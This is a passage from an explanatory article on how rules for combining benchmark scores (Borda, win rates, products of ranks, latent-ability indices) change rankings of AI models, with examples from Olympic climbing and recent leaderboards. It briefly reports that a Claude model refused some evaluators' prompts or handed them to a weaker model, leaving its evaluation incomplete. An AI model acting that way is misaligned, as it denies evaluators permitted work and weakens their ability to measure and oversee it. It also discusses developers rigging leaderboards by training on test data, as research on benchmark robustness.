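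Nayebi extends the result to longer tasks and to goals that the assistant has learned imperfectly. In these cases, the result limits the probability of a violation but doesn't rule one out. Corrigibility also doesn't guarantee that an assistant is useful. An assistant can meet the conditions and still do harm on average, unless someone reliably switches it off when it is about to act badly.

A small mistake in a priority formula can reverse its effect. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to write research ideas using a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets. An idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones therefore gets 7, while a perfect idea, which strict priority would rank first, gets only 5.

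Some researchers use strict priority in a random order. Lexicase selection, a method for evolving computer programs, shuffles the test cases each time it picks a parent for the next generation. It keeps the programs that do best on the first case, then the best of those on the second, until one program is left or the cases run out. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) mentions a variant called epsilon-lexicase for scores that can take any value, where exact ties would be rare.

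If the computer shuffled the three subjects in the same way, A, B and C would each win a third of the time, and the all-rounder with scores of 94, 74 and 59 would never win. *Lexicase Selection of Specialists* (2019) found that, on most problems, lexicase selection almost never used more than a third of the test cases to choose a parent. It picked specialists far more often than a standard method that compares programs by total error.

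## Scores built from ranks and wins

Unlike strict priority, rules built from ranks let every criterion count. In the best known, the Borda count, the best of n candidates on a criterion gets n − 1 points, the next gets n − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. The candidate with the most points over all the criteria wins.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Writing | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
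| A (95, 45, 40) | 1st (2 points) | 3rd (0) | 2nd (1) | 3 |
| B (60, 60, 60) | 3rd (0) | 2nd (1) | 1st (2) | 3 |
| C (80, 75, 30) | 2nd (1) | 1st (2) | 3rd (0) | 3 |

The three models tie. A leads C by 15 points in mathematics, but a 1-point lead would count the same. C's result would also stay the same if its writing score fell from 30 to 0.

A candidate earns one Borda point on a criterion for each rival it beats. Dividing those points by the number of rivals gives its win rate on that criterion, so Borda and mean win rate rank candidates in the same order when no scores are tied. Here each model wins three of its six comparisons, a win rate of 50%. Gordienko and colleagues note that HELM has used mean win rate, while MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into numerical representations, uses Borda.

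Scoring by rank puts narrow specialists at a disadvantage. A model that comes first on one of three criteria and last on the other two has a mean win rate of 33%, however large its lead. With ten criteria, a model that comes first on one and last on the other nine has 10%. A model in the middle of the field on every criterion has 50%.

Pairwise majority compares two candidates at a time, and the one ahead on more criteria wins. Here B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, so there is no overall winner. ELECTRE without a veto produces the same cycle, whereas Borda gives a three-way tie.

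### How the spacing of points decides who gains

Borda points fall by the same amount from each rank to the next, while other scoring systems have larger drops near the top or the bottom. Suppose five models take three tests. A specialist comes first, third and last, and a generalist comes third each time.

| Points for 1st to 5th | Specialist | Generalist | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 12 | 6 | Specialist |
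| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 (Borda) | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 10, 9, 8, 5, 0 | 18 | 24 | Generalist |

Large gaps in points between the top ranks reward first places, which suits specialists, while large gaps between the bottom ranks punish last places, which suits generalists. In sailing at the 1968 Olympics, where low scores were better, the gaps were slightly larger near the top. First place scored 0, second 3 and third 5.7, so a first and a third (5.7) beat two seconds (6).

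The political scientist Gary Cox measured this property with a single number:

(points for first place − average points) / (points for first place − points for last place)

*Nonconvergent Electoral Equilibria under Scoring Rules* (2013) defines his terms. A rule is best-rewarding if its number is above 1/2, worst-punishing if below 1/2 and intermediate if exactly 1/2. The numbers for the three systems in the table are 0.64, 0.50 and 0.36. With five candidates, the highest number is 0.8, for the rule that gives points only for first place. The lowest is 0.2, for the rule that gives the same points to everyone except the last.

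Cox studied where politicians position themselves on a left-right line when voters rank them by closeness. He proved that all candidates can settle on the same position only if the rule is worst-punishing or intermediate. Myerson (1999), in *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems*, describes Cox's threshold as a measure of the incentives for diversity and specialisation in candidates' positions.

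Cahan and Slinko (2016), in *Electoral Competition under Best-Worst Voting Rules*, study elections in which each voter gives one point to their favourite candidate and takes w points from their least favourite. If four candidates all stand at the centre, each gets a quarter of the first places and a quarter of the last places, and scores (1 − w)/4. A candidate who moves slightly to the left becomes the favourite of the left half of the voters and the least favourite of the right half, and scores (1 − w)/2.

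The move doubles the candidate's score. This helps the candidate if w is below 1, because the score is positive, and hurts if w is above 1, because the score is negative. Cahan and Slinko show that stable outcomes have candidates at different positions only when w is below 1, and that the positions move closer to the centre as w approaches 1.

The result applies only loosely to AI developers competing for win rate. A politician who moves left loses support on the right, but a model can get better at mathematics without getting worse at writing. The result applies best when developers have a fixed budget and must give up progress on some tests to gain on others.

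### The Tokyo climbing final

Sport climbing made its Olympic debut at the Tokyo Games, where men and women each competed for a single set of medals across three disciplines: speed (a race up a 15-metre wall), bouldering (short, hard climbs without ropes) and lead (climbing as high as possible in six minutes). The organisers multiplied each climber's three ranks, and the lowest product won.

Stinson and Stinson (2022), in *An analysis and critique of the scoring method used for sport climbing*, compare this method with adding the ranks, which gives the same order as Borda, and with adding the square roots of the ranks. Their figures for the men's final are below. The products match the official totals that World Climbing, the sport's governing body, gives in *First Ever Sport Climbing Olympic Gold for Ginés López*.

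| Climber | Ranks in speed, bouldering, lead | Product | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ginés López | 1, 7, 4 | 28 | 12 | 5.65 |
| Coleman | 6, 1, 5 | 30 | 12 | 5.69 |
| Schubert | 7, 5, 1 | 35 | 13 | 5.88 |
| Narasaki | 2, 3, 6 | 36 | 11 | 5.60 |
| Mickaël Mawem | 3, 2, 7 | 42 | 12 | 5.79 |
| Ondra | 4, 6, 2 | 48 | 12 | 5.86 |
| Duffy | 5, 4, 3 | 60 | 12 | 5.97 |

The three medallists were the three climbers who won a discipline. Ginés López took gold despite coming last in bouldering. Adding the ranks would have given gold to Narasaki, left five climbers tied for second and put Schubert, the bronze medallist, last. Adding the square roots of the ranks would also have given gold to Narasaki, with silver for Ginés López and bronze for Coleman.

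Pairwise majority would have produced no winner. Narasaki beat four of his six rivals in at least two disciplines but lost to Ginés López and Coleman. Ginés López lost to Schubert, Ondra and Duffy.

If Schubert had finished just behind Ondra in lead instead of just ahead, Ondra's product would have been 24 and he would have won gold instead of coming sixth. Schubert's would have been 70, the worst in the final. According to World Climbing, Schubert said afterwards that "it's all about the multiplication, so first place means so much".

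In the women's final, Noguchi came fourth in all three disciplines, while Mirosław won speed and came last in the other two. Both had a product of 64 (4 × 4 × 4 and 1 × 8 × 8). Noguchi won bronze only because the tie-break favoured whoever had finished ahead in more disciplines. If the ranks had been added instead of multiplied, Noguchi would have been third and Mirosław joint last.

### Why multiplying ranks favours specialists

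Multiplying ranks favours specialists, even though multiplying scores, as in a geometric mean, favours generalists. A product is most sensitive to changes in its smallest numbers, which are a candidate's worst results when they are scores and its best results when they are ranks. Improving a score from 10 to 20 doubles the product of the scores, while improving one from 90 to 100 adds only 11%. Moving from second place to first halves the product of the ranks, while moving from 20th to 19th cuts it by only 5%.

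Turning the ranks into points reverses the effect. The organisers could have given the seven men 7 points for first place in each discipline, 6 for second and so on down to 1, then multiplied each man's points and given gold to the highest product. Narasaki and Duffy would have tied for gold with 60. Duffy, who had the most even results, came last in the real event. The real medallists would have finished fourth (Coleman, 42), sixth (Ginés López, 28) and seventh (Schubert, 21).

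Stinson and Stinson also explain the effect with logarithms. Ranking by the product of the ranks is the same as ranking by the sum of their logarithms, which rise steeply at first and then more slowly. With the logarithms multiplied by 100, second place adds 69 points more than first, but 20th adds only about 5 more than 19th. With eight climbers, Cox's number is 0.64 for logarithms, 0.57 for square roots and 0.50 for plain ranks, so square roots are a compromise between the other two.

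The preference for first places affected who reached the final. In the men's qualifying round, 20 climbers competed for eight places. Bassa Mawem ranked 1st, 18th and 20th and came seventh overall, while Hojer ranked 11th, 9th and 9th and came twelfth. Adding the ranks would have put Mawem 17th and Hojer eighth. Stinson and Stinson suggest that the organisers may have wanted some speed specialists in the final, but think the result goes against the purpose of a combined event.

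Nguyen, Butler and Matthews (2022), in *An Examination of Sport Climbing Competition Format and Scoring System*, simulated 10,000 competitions to measure the value of a first place. They assumed that bouldering and lead results have a correlation of 0.75 and that speed results are unrelated to either. A climber who won any discipline in qualifying had a 99.3% chance of reaching the final. One who won any discipline in the final had an 85.3% chance of a medal, compared with 37.5% for a finalist picked at random.

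Speed specialists were still at a disadvantage, because a climber who is good at bouldering is usually good at lead too, and so gets two low ranks from much the same ability. In the extreme case where bouldering and lead ranks are identical, a finalist who won speed had a 20% chance of gold, compared with 91.3% for one who won bouldering or lead. As with averages, the number of related criteria can therefore matter as much as the rule. For the 2024 Games, the organisers gave speed its own medals and combined only bouldering and lead.

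### Arrow's theorem and unstable rankings

When scores are built from ranks, one competitor entering or leaving can change the order of the others. Nguyen and colleagues found an example in the women's final at the 2018 Youth Olympics, which also multiplied ranks. Meul came fourth and Krasovskaia fifth, but if Krasovskaia had not competed, the same performances would have given Meul the silver medal.

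Borda has the same weakness. Suppose a fourth model joins A, B and C, and is a slightly weaker copy of one of them:

| Fourth model | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Weaker copy of A (90, 40, 35) | 6 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Weaker copy of B (55, 55, 55) | 4 | 6 | 5 | B |
| Weaker copy of C (75, 70, 25) | 5 | 4 | 6 | C |

The original always beats its copy in all three subjects and gains 3 points, while the other two models beat the copy in only one or two. A developer could therefore improve a model's position by also entering a worse version of it. More generally, a specialist or generalist gains when the field contains many weaker models with the same pattern of strengths.

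The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule based only on rankings can avoid every problem of this kind. Applied to benchmarks with at least three models, his theorem says that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of test results.
- If every test places one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
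- No single test always decides the outcome.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two, not on other models.

Borda and mean win rate fail the last condition, because adding a model can change how A compares with B. Pairwise majority meets that condition but fails the first, because it can produce cycles. Strict priority fails the third, because the top criterion decides every comparison in which the models' scores on it differ.

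Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that use the size of the scores. Under a plain average of the original scores, adding a model never changes the order of two others, but someone has to decide how much a point on one test counts relative to a point on another. If the scores are min-max normalised first, adding a model can change the order of two others, as in the earlier example where adding a model that came last moved A above B.

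Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, measured how unstable real benchmarks are. They defined diversity as how differently a benchmark's tasks rank the models. It is 0 if all the tasks give the same ranking and 1 if the rankings are unrelated.

For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, researchers ranked the top 20% of models among themselves, then looked for the set of weaker models whose addition would change that order most. In over half of the benchmarks, at least one top model could move at least half the greatest possible distance in the ranking. More diverse benchmarks tended to be less stable, with a correlation of 0.61 between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed order.

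Zhang and Hardt took seven benchmarks that use averages and mixed random answers into the answer keys of some tasks. This doesn't change which model is best at a task but narrows the gaps between models, so it works like reducing the task's weight. The correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96. The most disruptive changes reversed the order of 12% of model pairs on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests with a diversity of 0.13, and 54% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has a diversity of 0.82.

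These figures describe the worst case, since the researchers chose the changes to do as much damage as possible. It is also debatable whether a change in a task's effective weight is "irrelevant". But the trade-off makes sense, because if every task ranks the models the same way, no reweighting or new entrant can change the overall order much. Tasks that rank models differently reveal specialists, but they also make the overall order depend on the details of the rule.

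### When majority rankings are consistent

Gordienko and colleagues looked for cycles in HELM's results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects. They used measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as criteria. On the formal logic test, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

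At least one cycle appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. That condition was easy to meet, because a subject counted if any three models formed a cycle under any three of six measures. In a wider test of smaller groups of models, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking 93.7% of the time, compared with 66.6% for random rankings. With nine models and three measures, the figure was 80%.

Rules that average ranks avoid cycles, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others. For each subject, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, this reversed the order of at least one of the 105 original pairs. In world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models, but it was faster than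 Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered only Claude 3 Opus's rank on time.

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real criteria don't produce every combination. Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns, any one of which guarantees that pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions. For the first two patterns, the guarantee holds only if the number of criteria is odd.

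1. **Single-peaked rankings.** Someone can arrange the models along a line so that each criterion has one favourite, and models do worse on that criterion the further they are from it in either direction.
2. **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of models splits into two groups such that every criterion places one whole group above the other. The criteria may disagree about which group is better.
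3. **Nearly identical rankings.** Any two criteria disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

With three models, rankings are single-peaked exactly when at least one model is never last. The rankings of A, B and C are not single-peaked, because each model is last in one subject. The rankings of three OpenAI models on questions about human ageing are. The November 2023 preview of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The June version came second on the other two measures, so it is never last, which makes a consistent ranking possible. It also beats each rival by two measures to one.

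The researchers tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures. In 46.5% of these combinations, at least one of the three patterns held in all 57 subjects. When all the measures were versions of accuracy, rankings were single-peaked in every subject for 99% of combinations. This fell to 33% when the measures included time or length. The guarantees therefore apply most often when the criteria largely agree, and the choice of rule matters least in those cases.

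Majority rankings can still be consistent without these patterns. In OpenML, a collection of 80 machine-learning datasets, only four met one of the conditions. However, 40 gave a consistent ranking, and another 21 had one model that beat every other model. When no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. For A, B and C, that group contains all three models.

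### How many tasks it takes to rig a leaderboard

Developers can raise a model's rank by training it on the test data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to cheat on to put a given model in first place. They assumed the model would get a perfect score on those tasks and its usual score on the rest. They repeated this for every model on the benchmarks MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks).

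| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The table shows the number of tasks needed for the median model. Mean win rate requires far more tasks than pairwise majority or the median score. Under those two rules, a developer never needs much more than half of the tasks, because once a model does well enough on half, its results on the others don't matter.

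Suppose a typical model scores 50% on each of 24 tasks and the leader averages 75%. The typical model would match the leader's mean score if it raised its scores on 12 tasks to 100%. Now suppose models are ranked by average win rate, and the typical model beats half of its rivals on each task while the leader beats 95% of them. Coming first on a task raises the typical model's win rate there from 50% to 100%, however large its lead, so it would need to come first on 22 tasks to overtake the leader.

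Under mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to cheat on is computationally hard, and no known method is fast in every case. This gives little protection in practice. Gordienko and colleagues ran the whole analysis on a laptop in about two hours.

Assuming perfect scores probably exaggerates the difference between the rules. A perfect score helps most under the mean, which takes the size of a gain into account. If cheating raised scores only a little, the mean would be harder to rig, but under mean win rate a small gain could still move a model past many others with similar scores. When the researchers adjusted the results for how much room each model had to improve, the figures for BIG-Bench Hard were 0.92 for mean win rate and 0.81 for the mean, a much smaller gap than 22 tasks against 13.

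Strong models also need to cheat on fewer tasks. For the quarter of models with the highest average scores on BIG-Bench Hard, the median number of tasks needed was 18 under mean win rate, 12 under pairwise majority, 10 under the median score and 9 under the mean. The developers of these models have the most realistic chance of reaching first place.

The study is good evidence that a model needs to do well across many of the benchmark's tasks to win on mean win rate, and that a few very high scores are not enough. It doesn't show that the winner has broad ability outside the benchmark, since a model trained on the answers to 22 tests may be no better at anything else. A model can also have a high mean win rate despite serious weaknesses. One that is first on 22 of 24 tasks and last on the other two has a win rate of 91.7%, higher than that of a model that beats 90% of its rivals on every task.

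Resistance to cheating is only one consideration in choosing a rule. HELM Capabilities, a new leaderboard introduced in 2025, used the mean score instead of HELM's earlier mean win rate. Its designers were concerned that win rates depend on which models are compared and can change a good deal with small differences in scores.

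## How much the choice of rule changes AI rankings

Among rules that respect dominance, the choice of rule can reverse the order of two AI models only if each beats the other on some benchmark. How often that happens depends on how far apart the models are. Suppose one model's lead over another varies from benchmark to benchmark, independently and with a normal distribution. If the average lead is twice the standard deviation, the stronger model wins a given benchmark 98% of the time and wins all of nine benchmarks 81% of the time. If the average lead is half the standard deviation, the figures are 69% and 4%. A ranking of models from several years may therefore look similar under any sensible rule, even if the order at the top depends on the rule.

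### A general factor in benchmark scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures this with principal component analysis. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

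The data covered benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it works as a measure of general capability.

The second component separated models that are good at acting as agents, for example by operating a computer, from models that are good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the title mentions "Claudiness". This component was barely larger than expected in random data, and the remaining ones looked like noise.

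Epoch AI's analysis has three limitations. Many scores were missing, and it estimated each one from the five nearest neighbours in the data, which may make profiles look more alike than they are. The data also mix older and newer models. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so part of the general factor probably reflects progress over time rather than differences between models released in the same month. Finally, the analysis dates from around the release of Gemini 3, before any of today's leading models.

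The general factor may reflect a single underlying ability that improves everything at once, or developers may be working separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the correlations could weaken whenever developers choose different priorities.

*ONEBENCH to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) replaced average scores with a rule based on ranks on four leaderboards. The rule gives each model a strength, and a model's chance of doing best on a question is its strength divided by the total strength of all the models tested. The reported correlations imply that the change reversed the order of about 0.5% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, about 6% on HELM, and about 10% and 18% on two leaderboards for models that handle images and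 text. By comparison, the Human Development Index's switch to a geometric mean reversed about 1% of country pairs.

Two rules of the same type can also disagree. Elo ratings, which come from chess and rise or fall after each head-to-head result, reversed the order of about 40% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to Elo's assumptions, which they think don't hold for AI models.

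### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Version 5 of this index, from October 2026, is a weighted mean of nine evaluations. Artificial Analysis gives these weights and scoring methods:

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | How a model earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Elo rating for long office projects |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Share of objectives met, or zero if it breaks a guardrail |
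| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer meets every criterion |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Weighted criteria, or zero if it fails an essential check |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Work passes every test |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Work passes every test |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | Correct answer |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Correct answers (10%) and avoiding false ones (5%) |
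| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Correct answer |

The index is fully compensatory between evaluations, so a model can make up for a poor coding average with a good score in science. But half of the total weight comes from evaluations with a veto or an all-or-nothing rule, where a model that writes excellent code but fails one essential check gets nothing for that attempt.

AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its Elo ratings have no natural zero or maximum. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It also freezes each model's rating when the model joins the index, so that models added later can't change the totals of earlier ones.

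The choice of evaluations can matter more than the formula. In version 4.3, from September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53. Artificial Analysis noted that Fable 5.1 was better on AA-Briefcase and SciCode, a scientific coding test, while Astra was better on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA.

Version 5 of the index dropped SciCode and added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science. In Anthropic's published figures, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 10.4 points on FrontierCode and 15.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science. With each test weighted at 15%, gaps of that size would give Astra an advantage of about 4 points on the index from the two new tests alone, even though both versions use a weighted mean.

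### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index assumes that each model has a single hidden, or latent, ability and estimates it from the available results rather than averaging scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced an earlier form of the index. The approach comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index uses 41 benchmarks and estimates their relative difficulty from models tested on more than one of them.

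Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model with C equal to D should score 50% on the benchmark. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability is 130 and GPT-5's is 150.

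This differs from an average in two main ways. First, a given score counts for more on a harder benchmark. A model with 60% on a hard test can rank above one with 80% on an easy test, whereas an average of reported scores would put the second model ahead.

Second, the data determine how much each benchmark counts. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. If both tests are equally noisy, an extra percentage point on ARC-AGI raises the index score of a model near the middle of the range about 2.6 times as much as one on WeirdML.

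These weights tend to put specialists at a disadvantage. A benchmark gets a steep slope if its scores rise quickly with general capability. One that ranks models very differently from the others gets a shallow slope or a high noise estimate, so an outstanding score on it adds little. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. But the index does not penalise unevenness itself, and a strong result can still offset a weak one.

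### Five current models under four rules

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's page for a model it released in November 2026, compares five models on 14 tests. Seven of the tests have a percentage score for every model:

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1 | 41.1 | 45.5 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 62.3 | 65.5 | 56.3 |
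| AutomationBench | 51.4 | 53.9 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 31.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 74.6 | 64.8 | 58.7 | 68.1 | 52.6 |
| OSWorld 2.1 | 89.3 | 81.5 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 83.5 |
| AA-Briefcase (rubric) | 66.1 | 61.8 | 61.2 | 52.0 | 61.5 |
| Chartography | 73.4 | 72.5 | 64.4 | 71.0 | 44.8 |

Fable 5.2 dominates three of its four rivals. It doesn't dominate Gemini, which scores 2.5 points higher on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. No other model dominates a rival, so dominance decides only three of the ten pairs.

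Gemini's seven scores add up to 436.8, which gives an arithmetic mean of 62.4. The seventh root of their product, the geometric mean, is 61.2, and the minimum is 41.1. Going down the table, Gemini beats 1, 1, 4, 2, 1, 3 and 3 of its four rivals. That is 15 wins out of 28, or 53.6%. The same calculations for all five models give:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Mean win rate |
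|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 67.7 (1st) | 66.4 (1st) | 49.1 (1st) | 96.4% (1st) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 62.4 (2nd) | 61.2 (2nd) | 41.1 (4th) | 53.6% (2nd) |
| Opus 5.5 | 60.3 (3rd) | 58.8 (3rd) | 42.5 (2nd) | 46.4% (3rd) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0 (4th) | 58.4 (4th) | 41.4 (3rd) | 39.3% (4th) |
| Fable 5.1 | 51.8 (5th) | 49.2 (5th) | 31.4 (5th) | 14.3% (5th) |

Three of the four rules give the same order. Under the fourth, the minimum, Gemini falls from second to fourth, and Opus 5.5 and Astra each move up one place. Only a very strict rule puts Opus 5.5 ahead of Gemini. Among power means, p must fall to about −11, compared with −1 for the harmonic mean. The geometric mean lowers the models' results by only 1 to 3 points because no model has a score near zero, whereas a single zero cut GPT-5's general intelligence score by more than half.

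Gemini's fall also rests on weak evidence. Under the minimum rule, second, third and fourth place are only 1.4 points apart, and chance could easily produce that gap on a test with 132 tasks, such as FrontierCode. Anthropic lists Gemini's FrontierCode score at medium effort, while most of the other scores are for the highest effort available. An extra 1.5 points on FrontierCode would put Gemini back in second place.

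Every model has its lowest score on FrontierCode or AutomationBench, so ranking by minimum score mostly compares performance on the two hardest tests. Ranking by maximum score would depend entirely on OSWorld, a test of computer use on which all five models get their highest scores. This rule would lift Fable 5.1 from last to third.

Small changes to the data matter about as much as the choice of rule. Opus 5.5 leads Astra by only 0.2 points on the arithmetic mean, and leaving out FrontierCode, OSWorld or AA-Briefcase would reverse their order.

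AA-Briefcase also has two scores. The table uses the share of pass-or-fail criteria that a model's work meets, and on this measure Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5, 66.1 to 61.2. The Elo rating also covers the quality of the analysis and presentation, and on that measure Opus 5.5 leads, 1,800 to 1,785. Using the Elo ratings for this test alone raises Opus 5.5's mean win rate to 57.1% and lowers Gemini's to 46.4%, so Opus 5.5 and Gemini swap places.

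Fable 5.2 stays first throughout. But Anthropic chose the tests, and a set chosen by Google or OpenAI might give a different leader.

### Missing results

An average can favour specialists when developers choose which results to publish. If the developers of the three models in the earlier example each report only their model's best subject, the average is just the model's highest score, so A gets 95, C gets 80 and B gets 60. If they report the best two, C gets 77.5, A gets 70 and B still gets 60, because B has no weaker result to leave out.

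Missing results can distort an average even if nobody is hiding anything. Anthropic's table gives scores for Astra but not Gemini on three tests: a robot simulation (29.8), a set of freelance jobs (20.8) and Humanity's Last Exam (57.2). If each model's average includes all of its own results, Astra gets 52.8 and Gemini 62.4, so Gemini's lead grows from 2.4 points to 9.6. Most of that lead comes from Gemini having no scores on the first two tests, which are very hard.

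Some gaps arise because testers can't get a reliable result. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic uses the scores of a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in the Fable 5.2 column of its own table for two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test.

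The simplest remedy is to compare models only on tests they have all taken, as in the calculation above. This discards half of Anthropic's table, and with more models there may be no shared tests left.

A better but more expensive remedy is for one organisation to run every test itself, as Artificial Analysis does. It also requires models that can't process images to answer the 272 of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions that include pictures, using only the text. Raschka notes that a model's page may still show an estimated total while an evaluation is pending. His own comparison leaves a category blank if any result in it is missing, but counts a real zero as zero.

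Counting every missing result as zero would remove the incentive to hide a bad score, but it would unfairly lower the scores of models that nobody has tested yet.

Latent-ability models can correct for differences in benchmark difficulty. Suppose one benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and another 150, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 73% on the first and 27% on the second. If its developer publishes only the first score, its average score rises from 50% to 73%, but its estimated capability stays at 140.

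They don't correct for selective reporting of a specialist's strengths. Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150, and a specialist scores 73% on one and 27% on the other. Its estimated capability is 150 if both results are reported, but 160 if only the better one is.

Epoch AI therefore combines developers' figures with its own tests and with independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad. It also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes give little information about how capable a model is.

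Another option is to rank models separately on each question and then combine the rankings. Ghosh and colleagues found that their way of doing this still agreed closely with average-score rankings when up to 95% of the results were missing. A method like this works best when results are missing for reasons unrelated to how well the model would have done. If a developer withholds its model's worst results, even a complete set of comparisons on the remaining questions will make the model look too good.

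### Measuring breadth separately from level

In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and co-authors proposed measuring an AI system's capability separately from how evenly that capability is spread. They called an agent fully general if it succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty and fails at every harder one.

Suppose two models each solve five out of ten tasks. One solves the five easiest, while the other solves some hard tasks and fails some easy ones. They have the same success rate, but the first is more general. Measuring generality this way requires a reliable scale of difficulty, which is hard to establish because a task that is easy for people may be hard for AI.

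The simplest measure of evenness, the gap between a model's highest and lowest scores, shows why difficulty matters. In Anthropic's table, Astra has the smallest gap, at 38.1 points. But this is partly because it has the lowest score of the five on OSWorld, the easiest test. One way to adjust for difficulty is to subtract the five models' average on each test before measuring the gap:

| Model | Gap between highest and lowest scores | Gap after subtracting each test's average |
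|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 40.2 | 5.7 |
| Opus 5.5 | 44.7 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 40.4 | 12.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.1 | 14.3 |
| Fable 5.1 | 52.1 | 21.4 |

After this adjustment, Fable 5.2 is the most even model as well as the strongest, and Astra is the second most uneven. Opus 5.5 and Astra have almost the same arithmetic mean, but Astra is much more uneven. Astra is 5.8 points above average on Chartography, a test of reading charts, and 8.5 below on AA-Briefcase. The adjusted gaps depend on which models are compared, and with only seven tests, one unusual result can change them a lot.

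Newer indices increasingly publish scores for separate fields alongside the total. Epoch AI has indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as its general one. In Epoch AI's example, a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general score of 160. The 5-point difference shows a relative strength in mathematics, and it already takes the difficulty of the tests into account. But Epoch AI needs only two benchmarks to calculate a score for a field, so small differences between fields may be noise.

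ONEBench lets users define their own criterion. A biochemist can search its pool of questions for "immunology" or "antibodies" and get a ranking based only on the questions that match. A model that specialises in that field can then come first, whatever its overall rank. However, a narrow search may leave too few questions for a reliable ranking.

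## How one developer responds to a scoring rule

When a developer knows the scoring rule in advance, the best profile to build depends on the rule and on how much effort an extra point takes.

Suppose a developer has 11 units of effort, such as money or researchers' time, to divide between mathematics, coding and writing. Its score in each subject is

score = k × √effort

where k is 3 for mathematics and 1 for coding and writing. Doubling any score therefore takes four times as much effort, and the same effort brings three times as many points in mathematics as in the other two subjects. The developer wants the highest overall score and has no rivals to worry about.

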